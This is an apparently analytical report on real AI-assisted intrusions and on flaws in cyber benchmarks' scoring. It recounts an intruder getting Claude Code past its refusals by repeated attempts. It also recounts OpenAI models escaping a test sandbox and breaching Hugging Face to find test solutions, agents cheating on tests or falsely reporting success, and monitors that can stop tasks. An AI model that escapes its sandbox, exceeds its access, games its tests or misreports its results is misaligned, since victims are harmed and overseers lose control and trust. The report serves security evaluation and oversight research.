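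OpenAI also considers the risk that the model attacks a system even when no user is malicious, as its models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that in a simulated version of that test, without cyber safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In many of OpenAI's products, a separate monitor reads the released model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs alongside the model, so some harm could happen before it stops the task.

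More models now need this protection. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, its cheaper alternative to Astra, as only High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical by mid-November.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 is not subject to any such controls. So far, the main protection has been that Kimi K3 couldn't complete an attack on the real systems in *FrontierCyber*.

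## Attack categories in recorded AI-assisted intrusions

Criminals and spies used AI models in real intrusions well before OpenAI rated any model Critical. The published cases include several of the attack categories that evaluators test, but the intruders also relied heavily on stolen passwords and keys.

### The breach of Mexican government systems

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an intruder used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). The breach affected tax records, patient files, vehicle records and electoral systems. VentureBeat's figure of 195 million taxpayers exceeds Mexico's population, so it presumably counts records rather than people. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, uncovered the breach, and researchers recovered much of the evidence from servers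 the intruder controlled.

MITRE lists the breach as campaign C0064 and records two of the web categories. The intruder had Claude Code exploit a flaw in an internet-facing server at the federal tax authority to gain remote command execution, and also had it plant a webshell on a public portal. Check Point Research adds that the intruder gained root access to a civil registry server, which is privilege escalation in the strict sense. The agent also searched and copied databases. SQL injection can expose the same kind of data, but the agent used ordinary queries and access the intruder already had.

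Trend Micro analysed the intrusion separately. TrendAI's *Vibe Hacking* describes a server that the intruder left exposed and that held a record of their conversations with the agent. It shows that the intruder compromised six government bodies in nine days, which is consistent with a total of nine agencies over the whole period.

The conversations also show the intruder supervising the agent and interrupting it when it went in the wrong direction. Check Point Research reports that the AI carried out 5,317 commands in response to 1,088 instructions, or about five commands per instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data, and the intruder used its output to set new tasks for Claude. Claude often refused requests that named a government target, but the intruder got past the refusals after repeated attempts.

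Some of the attacks failed. In cases TrendAI saw, the agent found no route to other machines because the victim had configured its systems well. The intruder also got into a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 files from that intrusion for *AI in the Breach*, and most were attack scripts written by AI. Claude identified an industrial control interface as a valuable target without being told to look for one, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). Claude's attempts to guess the password failed.

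Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. TrendAI describes a Spanish-speaking person or group, while Check Point Research describes a single, financially motivated operator. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved, according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. The evidence for what the AI did is strong because two sets of researchers worked from the intruder's own records, but those records contain little information about who the intruder was.

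### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying operation that used Claude Code. MITRE ATT&CK's entry on it, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* (C0062), dates the operation to September 2025 and reports about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

The agent got into one espionage target through server-side request forgery, a flaw from *AutoEG*'s smallest category. Once inside, the agent collected passwords and keys and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It also created an account for later access and searched internal databases for secrets.

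People chose the strategy and kept control of the most consequential step. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic study that returns to the case, that a person directed the final transfer of data to the attackers' machine. VentureBeat says the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That share describes how the attackers divided the labour. It doesn't measure how much the AI contributed to the outcome, because one decision about whom to attack can matter more than a hundred scans.

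There is less public evidence for this case than for the Mexican one. Anthropic detected the activity by monitoring its own service and published no technical traces that others could look for. According to Check Point Research, independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason. MITRE calls the group "likely China nexus", but its account of the break-in cites Anthropic's report, so it isn't a second source. Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions and the agent's replies, so it is a good source on what the AI did, but the public can't check its conclusion about who employed the attackers.

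The number of successful break-ins is also unclear. Guru and colleagues write that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but they don't say how many of the 30 it compromised.

### An operator who sorted attacks by type of flaw

In September 2026, the threat intelligence company Hunt.io described a campaign whose operator wrote separate instructions for AI agents for each type of flaw (*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, 2026). The types included SQL injection, command execution, file upload, exposure of sensitive data and forged requests, all of which have close equivalents in *AutoEG* or *CVE-Bench*. This is some evidence that the test categories match how attackers think about their work, though both sets of categories probably come from ordinary security testing.

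The operator gave short objectives, and a framework turned them into tasks for specialised agents running on Claude, Qwen or DeepSeek. The framework could swap one model for another without changing the task. If one provider had banned the operator's account, the operator could presumably have continued with another provider's model or with downloaded weights.

Hunt.io confirmed three compromises. The most extensive was in the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing, where the operator obtained 822 staff account records and documents with patient information. The operator used webshells to run commands, steal credentials, query databases and copy files, so one break-in again covered several categories. Of the other two compromises, one exposed data from an education platform and the other gave the operator root access to the database of a university's card system.

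The agents' work was uneven. One agent reported a successful attack without enough evidence, and other agents kept receiving tasks that assumed the attack had succeeded, even though more than 27 follow-up tests failed. A benchmark's grader would have rejected the claim at once. Real attackers have to build that check themselves, and frequent false reports would waste much of the time that automation saves.

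It is unclear how much of the Fengtai intrusion the AI carried out, because Hunt.io attributes some steps to "the operator" and others to "the agent" without explaining the division. Hunt.io also says the exploitation depended on conventional scripts, public exploit code and leaked passwords. The evidence came from five directories that the operator had left open on the internet. The operator is described as "Chinese-speaking", which doesn't identify an employer. The targets make the employer harder to guess, since they included a Taiwanese party archive and Indonesia's foreign ministry as well as Fengtai, a district of Beijing.

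### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face used some of the same attack categories, but it wasn't misuse, because no person directed it.

Hugging Face made the intrusion public before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials over a weekend. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events.

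Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, with their refusals reduced for the test, had carried out the intrusion while taking *ExploitGym*. The models had been looking for the test's solutions and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They first gained internet access by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied packages to the test environment. They then used exposed credentials and further unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers.

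According to the technical report that OpenAI published later, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained root access to at least one production machine, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They first read files they should not have been able to read, then ran commands, then gained more privileges. They went from the first command to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part.

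OpenAI describes the actions as unintended. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) also concludes that no human directed the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Human decisions still affected the course of the incident. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' behaviour inside OpenAI's network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI removed the access the agents had gained and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

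Responsibility is clearer here than in any of the other cases because OpenAI admitted it and the two companies' records match. OpenAI found credentials in the agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered the connection separately, after an alert on 19 July.

The intrusion shows that models can use the abilities measured in tests against a working company with its own security team, at least when they have reduced safeguards and a great deal of computing power. Someone who wanted the same result could presumably have asked a model for it, but the intrusion doesn't show how often criminals do such things. OpenAI isn't the only developer with this problem. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

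When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack data. The staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

### Anthropic's map of malicious use

Single cases can't show which techniques are common, so Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The median account used 16 different techniques, so an observation seems to be roughly one technique used by one account. An observation isn't an attack, and many of the accounts may never have broken into anything.

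| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malicious software | 67% |
| Disguising code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 55% |
| Moving to other machines in a network | 6.5% |

So most attackers used Claude to prepare, and relatively few used it to move through a victim's network, the skill that cyber ranges measure.

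Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or possible harm. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a high score. They explain that the score measures how much concern an account deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

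In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), moving between machines was the strongest marker of a high risk score. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Webshells, stolen login details, logging in to remote machines and packaging data for removal were all three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts. Technical skill and the number of techniques used were weak predictors of the score. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

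Some of this pattern probably comes from the way the score works, since an attacker who is active inside a network already has a victim and therefore tends to get more points for harm. Guru and colleagues found that their measure of skill hardly distorted the ranking, but they don't report a similar test for harm. The finding is still useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it is partly circular as evidence that webshells or lateral movement make an attacker more dangerous.

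The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. I would take the direction of this trend more seriously than its size, because the median number of techniques stayed at 16 and the shift towards work inside victims' networks was modest. If many accounts had scores just below the medium threshold, a small general increase could have moved a lot of them over it. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

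### What ATT&CK doesn't record

The 2025 espionage group got the maximum score of 100, but it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group was dangerous because of the software it had built around Claude, not because of its techniques. That software let the agent link one stage of an attack to the next and decide for itself what to try.

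ATT&CK has no entry for how much an AI model decides during an intrusion. Suppose two intruders attack online shops with the same five techniques. The first types every command and needs a week per shop. The second sets a goal in the evening, and by morning an agent has attacked 20 shops. Both intruders' attacks would have the same ATT&CK entries. MITRE and TrendAI both label these AI-assisted campaigns with ATT&CK's entry for obtaining AI tools, but that entry records only that the intruder had a model.

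ATT&CK remains a sensible list of things to defend against, because a company that blocks a technique blocks it for people and AI agents alike. It is less adequate for estimating how fast an intrusion will move or how many victims one person can attack. The attack categories in the web tests have the same limitation. Anthropic says it is discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

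These cases show that intruders have used AI to achieve remote command execution, plant webshells and gain higher privileges on real systems. They don't show how often this happens or succeeds, because nobody knows the total number of attempts.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Check Point Research says that every operation in its digest was discovered through the attackers' mistakes or an AI provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. Suppose there were 1,000 AI-assisted intrusions in a year, 100 by careless attackers and 900 by careful ones, and researchers discovered 30% of the first group and 1% of the second. They would know of 30 intrusions by careless attackers and 9 by careful ones, so careless attackers would account for about three quarters of the known cases but only a tenth of all cases. Victims can sometimes detect such attacks, as Hugging Face did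 with its own AI-assisted monitoring, but those intruders weren't trying to avoid a police investigation.

Claude's prominence is probably misleading for similar reasons. Anthropic can see how people use its models and publishes what it finds, but nobody monitors a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify, which may overrepresent attackers who did much of their work through the model. Most of the other reports come from companies that sell security products and benefit from interest in AI attacks, although this matters little for the Mexican case because enough evidence was recovered.

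The sample is more useful for showing what the tests leave out. Stolen or exposed credentials helped the intruders in all four main cases, including the one in which the models could find new flaws. A web test would resemble these intrusions more closely if it included some exposed passwords for the model to find.

### Whether attackers need new flaws

OpenAI's Critical threshold gives a lot of weight to finding and exploiting unknown flaws. A common objection is that attackers do well enough with old ones, and MITRE's list of intrusions through public-facing systems offers plenty of support for it. Five groups on the list, from the state hackers APT29 to the ransomware group Play, exploited the same 2018 flaw in Fortinet's network equipment. The AI-assisted cases look similar. The operator in Hunt.io's case was actively using eight known vulnerabilities, one of them from 2014, and the intruder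 in Mexico tried a Linux flaw from 2016. MITRE's list probably understates the use of new flaws, because investigators more easily recognise attacks they have seen before, but many successful groups clearly don't depend on them.

On this view, AI adds little. TrendAI writes that AI agents "cannot conjure vulnerabilities and misconfigurations", and that organisations with good basic security will still be hard to break into. Installing updates removes the flaws that most of these attackers relied on.

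Check Point Research accepts that the techniques are old but argues that AI changes their speed and scale, so that one operator can do the work of an advanced team. In a hypothetical example, a break-in at a small online shop is worth $200 to a criminal, and one shop in 50 has a certain old flaw. If attacking a shop takes $50 worth of skilled work, each success costs $2,500 on average, far more than it earns. If an agent can do it for $1, each success costs $50 on average and leaves a profit of $150. Thousands of shops that were too small to attack are then worth attacking, even though the flaw is the same.

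The evidence for this reply is suggestive so far. Check Point Research describes one operation in which attackers scanned millions of websites for a single known flaw and compromised more than 900, a tiny fraction but still many victims. However, they used AI mainly to maintain their software and pick out the most valuable victims, and criminals were scanning the internet in bulk long before language models. In another case, attackers exploited a flaw within 12 hours of its announcement, when no public exploit was available. Check Point Research thinks this fits a pattern of attackers using AI to build exploits from announcements, but a skilled person might have done this without AI.

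Both sides can be right about the attackers seen so far. If old flaws are enough and AI makes them cheaper to exploit, one-day tests are the better guide to ordinary crime, especially if they record the cost of each success. Zero-day results matter most to organisations that already update promptly, because known flaws give an attacker little to use against them. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that models can now find new flaws in such systems, so TrendAI's argument is only partly reassuring. Even so, when OpenAI's agents tried to get root access to one of OpenAI's own machines that month, they downloaded and adapted the public exploit for a recently published Linux flaw.

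## Audits of the tests and their scoring

One-day and zero-day tests are useful guides to real attacks only if their scores are accurate. Several groups have examined the tests and found errors, some large enough to change which model looks more dangerous.

### Credit for attacks that didn't happen

A grader can pass an agent that didn't reach its objective, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is, or fail an agent that did, which makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose an agent has to change an order in an online shop's database. If the shop's own software updates the orders every night, a grader that looks for any change will pass an agent that did nothing. If the grader checks only one of two order tables, it will fail an agent that changed the other.

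Zhu and colleagues found several false successes when they revised *CVE-Bench* for version 2.0. They used the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of checks for tests of AI agents that they help develop. The first of its two main requirements, "task validity", is that an agent can complete a task only if it has the skill the task is meant to measure. The second, "outcome validity", is that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

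One fault was in the forged-request tasks, where the agent has to make the web application contact an outside server. A GPT-4o agent kept passing a fairly complex one, which made the researchers suspicious, and they found that the agent had itself triggered the check without attacking the application. Another fault was in some of the SQL injection tasks, where the grader accepted a trace in the database's logs that could appear even if the injected text never ran.

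The correction for forged requests affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%. The correction for SQL injection affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%. These figures can't be percentage points of the total score, because three tasks are only 7.5% of the benchmark's 40 and nine are 22.5%. If the 32.5% refers to the nine affected tasks, the correction removed about three successes, or seven points of the total score. If it is a relative fall in the total score, an agent that had scored 25% would drop to about 17%. Either error would be substantial, because the best agents of 2025 scored 13% to 25% on this benchmark.

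The researchers also fixed two tasks in which a failed login counted as a success, and one in which anyone could open the administrator's page without a password. Scores from the original version are therefore probably somewhat too high. OpenAI's 90% score for GPT-5.3-Codex came from version 1.0, so it may include some false successes, unless OpenAI had corrected the checks itself.

Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's CAISI, used an AI tool to search records of the agency's past test runs for the same problem. In at least 4.8% of the records from CAISI's internal version of *CVE-Bench*, the agent had succeeded by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. If a model succeeded in 20% of its attempts and 4.8 points of that came from crashes, about a quarter of its successes would be false. A crash that counts as cheating in CAISI's version can be a legitimate success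 in the public version, which accepts taking the site down as one of its eight outcomes.

Agents looked up answers online in at least 0.3% of the Cybench records. Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing records for cheating, closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly in the agent's instructions.

According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests, so staff review the records by hand before publishing a score. Agent benchmarks that don't test cyberattacks can also be gamed. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular ones without completing a single task.

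### Successes that earn no credit

False failures are harder to notice because failed attacks are rarely surprising enough for anyone to investigate. In *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, Bulanek (2026) claims that the benchmark's grader sometimes crashes and that these crashes count as failed attacks. The claim is unconfirmed, and Bulanek's company sells automated security testing.

Evaluators can avoid this kind of error by recording technical faults separately from failed attacks. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this in its tests of long attacks. The choice can affect even a strong model's score. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy in 11 of 11 completed runs, a rate of 100%. Counting the run that an infrastructure fault ended as a failure would have lowered the rate to 92%.

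Timing can also cause errors. Before version 2.0 of *CVE-Bench*, the result of a run could depend on whether the web application or the grader was ready first. Zhu and colleagues fixed this and set longer time limits.

In *AutoEG*, a language model judges during each run whether the attack has worked. Yang and colleagues didn't consider it fully reliable, so they checked the final results separately, mostly with fixed rules. These checks correct the score, but if the model wrongly reports a success during a run, the system has already stopped revising an exploit that it might have been able to repair.

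### Refusals that look like inability

A model that refuses a task gets the same zero as a model that can't do it. For example, Claude 3.7 came last with the full *AutoEG* system, at 72%. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to refusals in the first stage, where the model works out how to trigger the flaw. Claude passed that stage for 77% of flaws, while the other models passed it for 83% to 96%. In the second stage, which carries out the attack, Claude's 89% success rate was about as good as theirs.

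If Claude had passed the first stage as often as the others did on average, its overall score would have been roughly:

0.90 × 0.89 ≈ 80%

That would have put it level with GPT-4o. The estimate depends on the researchers' explanation, which they based on manual inspection.

Refusals distort the scores of some newer models much more. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave models each of 39 Cybench puzzles three times and scored every refusal as a failure. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

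| Model | Success rate | Attempts refused, out of 117 | Success rate on the remaining attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 7 | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86% | 0 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79% | 10 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 5 | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 66% | 39 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% | 106 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | – |

Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts that it didn't refuse, so its 9% score is almost useless as a measure of its skill. Kassianik and colleagues make the same point about Fable 5's score of zero. The last column isn't a fair measure of capability either, because a model may refuse hard puzzles more often than easy ones.

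Government evaluators can often get versions of closed models with fewer safeguards, which most outside researchers can't. Even these versions may refuse requests. For its capability tests, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used US models without their usual external filters, but the models still had their refusal training, so their scores could be slightly low.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, a June 2026 study, suggests that a model's refusal rate varies too much between test settings to be measured once and used to correct its other scores. The researchers gave eight models 20 web tasks, five times each. With vulnerable pages built into realistic websites, six of the eight refused at most 5% of the time. With simple demonstration pages at real-looking web addresses, three of those six refused 85% to 100% of the time, and a fourth refused 70%. Claude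 Sonnet 4.5 refused every task in the simple setting and none in the realistic one.

A model that almost never refuses in one test may refuse very often in another, so evaluators need to count refusals in their own test and publish the number next to the score.

### Categories too small to compare

Scores for single attack categories often rest on very few flaws. Suppose a model succeeds at 4 of 5 webshell tasks. Its score is 80%, but a somewhat better or much worse model could easily have got the same result. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs from:

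[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of independent tasks and z is 1.96.

| Result | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

A second model that succeeded at 2 of the 5 tasks would score 40%, half the first model's score. But if the two models were equally good and had six successes between them, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time.

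The three smallest categories in *AutoEG* have only four to eight flaws each. Multiple objectives and repeated runs give more results than flaws, but these extra results add less than they seem to, because a model that can't trigger a flaw will fail every objective that depends on it. If five flaws have six objectives each, and the correlation between results on the same flaw is 0.5, the 30 tasks are about as informative as:

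30 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 9 independent tasks

When a test has many small categories, they are also the most likely to rank first or last by chance. A developer who used *AutoEG* to decide which type of attack to guard against could easily be misled.

The same problem affects difficulty levels. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 separate cyber tasks, only eight of them expert-level, so a single task can change a model's expert score by up to 12.5 percentage points. Each model had five attempts per task. More attempts would make the estimate of a model's ability on those eight tasks more precise, but estimating its ability on expert work in general would require more tasks. CAISI published a wider confidence interval for Kimi K3 than for other models because the Kimi K3 estimate came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

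### Budgets and agent software

A limit on the number of tries can reverse the ranking of two approaches. In *AutoEG*, direct prompting beat the published agent VulnBot with all four models when both had three tries. When VulnBot could continue until it stopped on its own, it beat direct prompting with all four. Testing under only one of these conditions would not have shown that the ranking depends on the limit.

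Limits also affect models unequally. In experiments by Kassianik and colleagues, DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged about 145 tool uses per attempt, while GPT-5.5 averaged 21. A cap of 30 actions, roughly what *CVE-Bench* allowed in 2025, would barely affect GPT-5.5 but would cut off most of DeepSeek v4 Flash's work.

Better tools don't help every model. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, adding web search and a more capable command line to an early Cybench test raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to between 10% and 15%. Claude's gain was one task out of 40, which is weak evidence that the tools helped it.

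Even the same agency can get different scores for the same model on the same test. In July 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on *ExploitBench* in its full assessment and 24% in its later comparison with Kimi K3. CAISI didn't explain the difference, which could come from changed settings or ordinary variation between runs.

Some people who use open-weight models for security work complain that AISI's tests understate what these models can do. They argue that Kimi K3 needs a lot of tokens and probably reached the 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones while still making progress. AISI partly agrees, saying that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" the maximum capability of open-weight models because it didn't tune its software or prompts for them.

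The word "slightly" seems reasonable for GLM-5.2. When AISI raised the token limit on separate tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, GLM-5.2 still performed like the same closed models. CAISI, using the developer's recommended settings, also found its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) places it in a similar range, though with lower reliability. All three evaluators could have missed the same hidden ability, but a large error seems unlikely.

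The complaint is harder to dismiss for Kimi K3, because the two governments ran only a few tests on it. With a larger budget, it might well have had more than one success in ten on The Last Ones. But Mythos Preview was still progressing near the same limit, so a larger budget might also have helped the closed models, and the gap between open and closed models wouldn't necessarily have narrowed.

### What each success costs

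Evaluators can report how the success rate changes with spending, rather than choosing a single budget that may be unfair. Kassianik and colleagues allowed up to $2.10 per attempt, then calculated how each model would have done with less. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the puzzles within $0.80 and 86.4% within $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved most of its puzzles for less than $0.80.

With a limit of $0.80 per attempt, DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 89 attempts for about $30, or 34 cents per success. Raising the limit added 12 successes for another $18, or about $1.50 each. An attacker who can choose among many targets would stop at the lower limit and try another target, while one who wants a particular company's data might pay more.

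Average costs can mislead when a model refuses often. By Irregular's measure of cost per success, Sol's successes cost about 14 cents each and GPT-5.5's about 39 cents. The paper's figures are about three times as high, apparently because the cost of all three rounds was divided by the number of puzzles solved in an average round. Sol looks cheap mainly because it refused most attempts, and refusing costs almost nothing. Because of those refusals, the few puzzles it solved may also have been easier.

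AISI avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by comparing costs only on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro is weaker on long attacks, but on tasks within its ability, an attacker could make more than 40 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

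Publishing success rates across the full range of costs would fix the problem of arbitrary budgets and let readers compare tests that allowed different numbers of attempts. It wouldn't fix faulty grading, because counting a failed attack as a success makes the attack look both cheaper and more likely to work than it is.

Kassianik and colleagues also tested defence by asking agents to investigate attacks recorded in a company's logs. Doubling the budget of DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. This suggests that larger budgets may help attackers more than investigators, but the result comes from one model and an old public exercise whose answers some models may have memorised.

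### Where long attacks fail

A final pass-or-fail score is especially uninformative for attacks with many steps. GLM-5.2 solved none of the long scenarios in *CyScenarioBench*, but Irregular reports that the model often completed the scouting or an early break-in.

Partial credit shows how far a model got, but not whether it had the chance to use the skill being tested. Suppose a test is meant to show whether an agent can remember a password from an internal wiki and use it an hour later on a backup server. In 100 runs, the agent finds the password 60 times and uses it correctly in 54 of those runs. Its overall success rate of 54% suggests a poor memory, but it succeeds in 90% of the runs in which it finds the password, so its main weakness is searching the wiki.

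Shao and colleagues designed tests to distinguish failures of the tested skill from failures earlier in the task. They placed checkpoints along each task and recorded whether the agent reached the point where it needed the skill. In their main experiment, the agent had to find a piece of information, complete between 2 and 20 other actions, and then use the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at this, but many of its failures came before it had seen the information.

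To test the explanation, the researchers sent the agent a hint that cleared up a confusion early in the task without revealing the information it was looking for. In matched runs, they sent a message of the same length with no useful content. The agent found the information in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% of runs with the uninformative message. Because the hint was the only intended difference, this is better evidence than reading records of failed runs and guessing at the cause.

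The method could also help explain why models stall on AISI's ranges, which step counts alone can't do. It would have made some failures in *AgentCyberRange* easier to interpret too. In some runs, agents never found the passwords in the company wiki, so those runs don't show whether the agents could have used them.

However, a diagnosis may not hold for newer models. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint made the model less likely to find the information, and many of its failures came later in the task. Evaluators would have to repeat the diagnosis for each new model, and a defender could otherwise be relying on a weakness found last year that current models no longer have.
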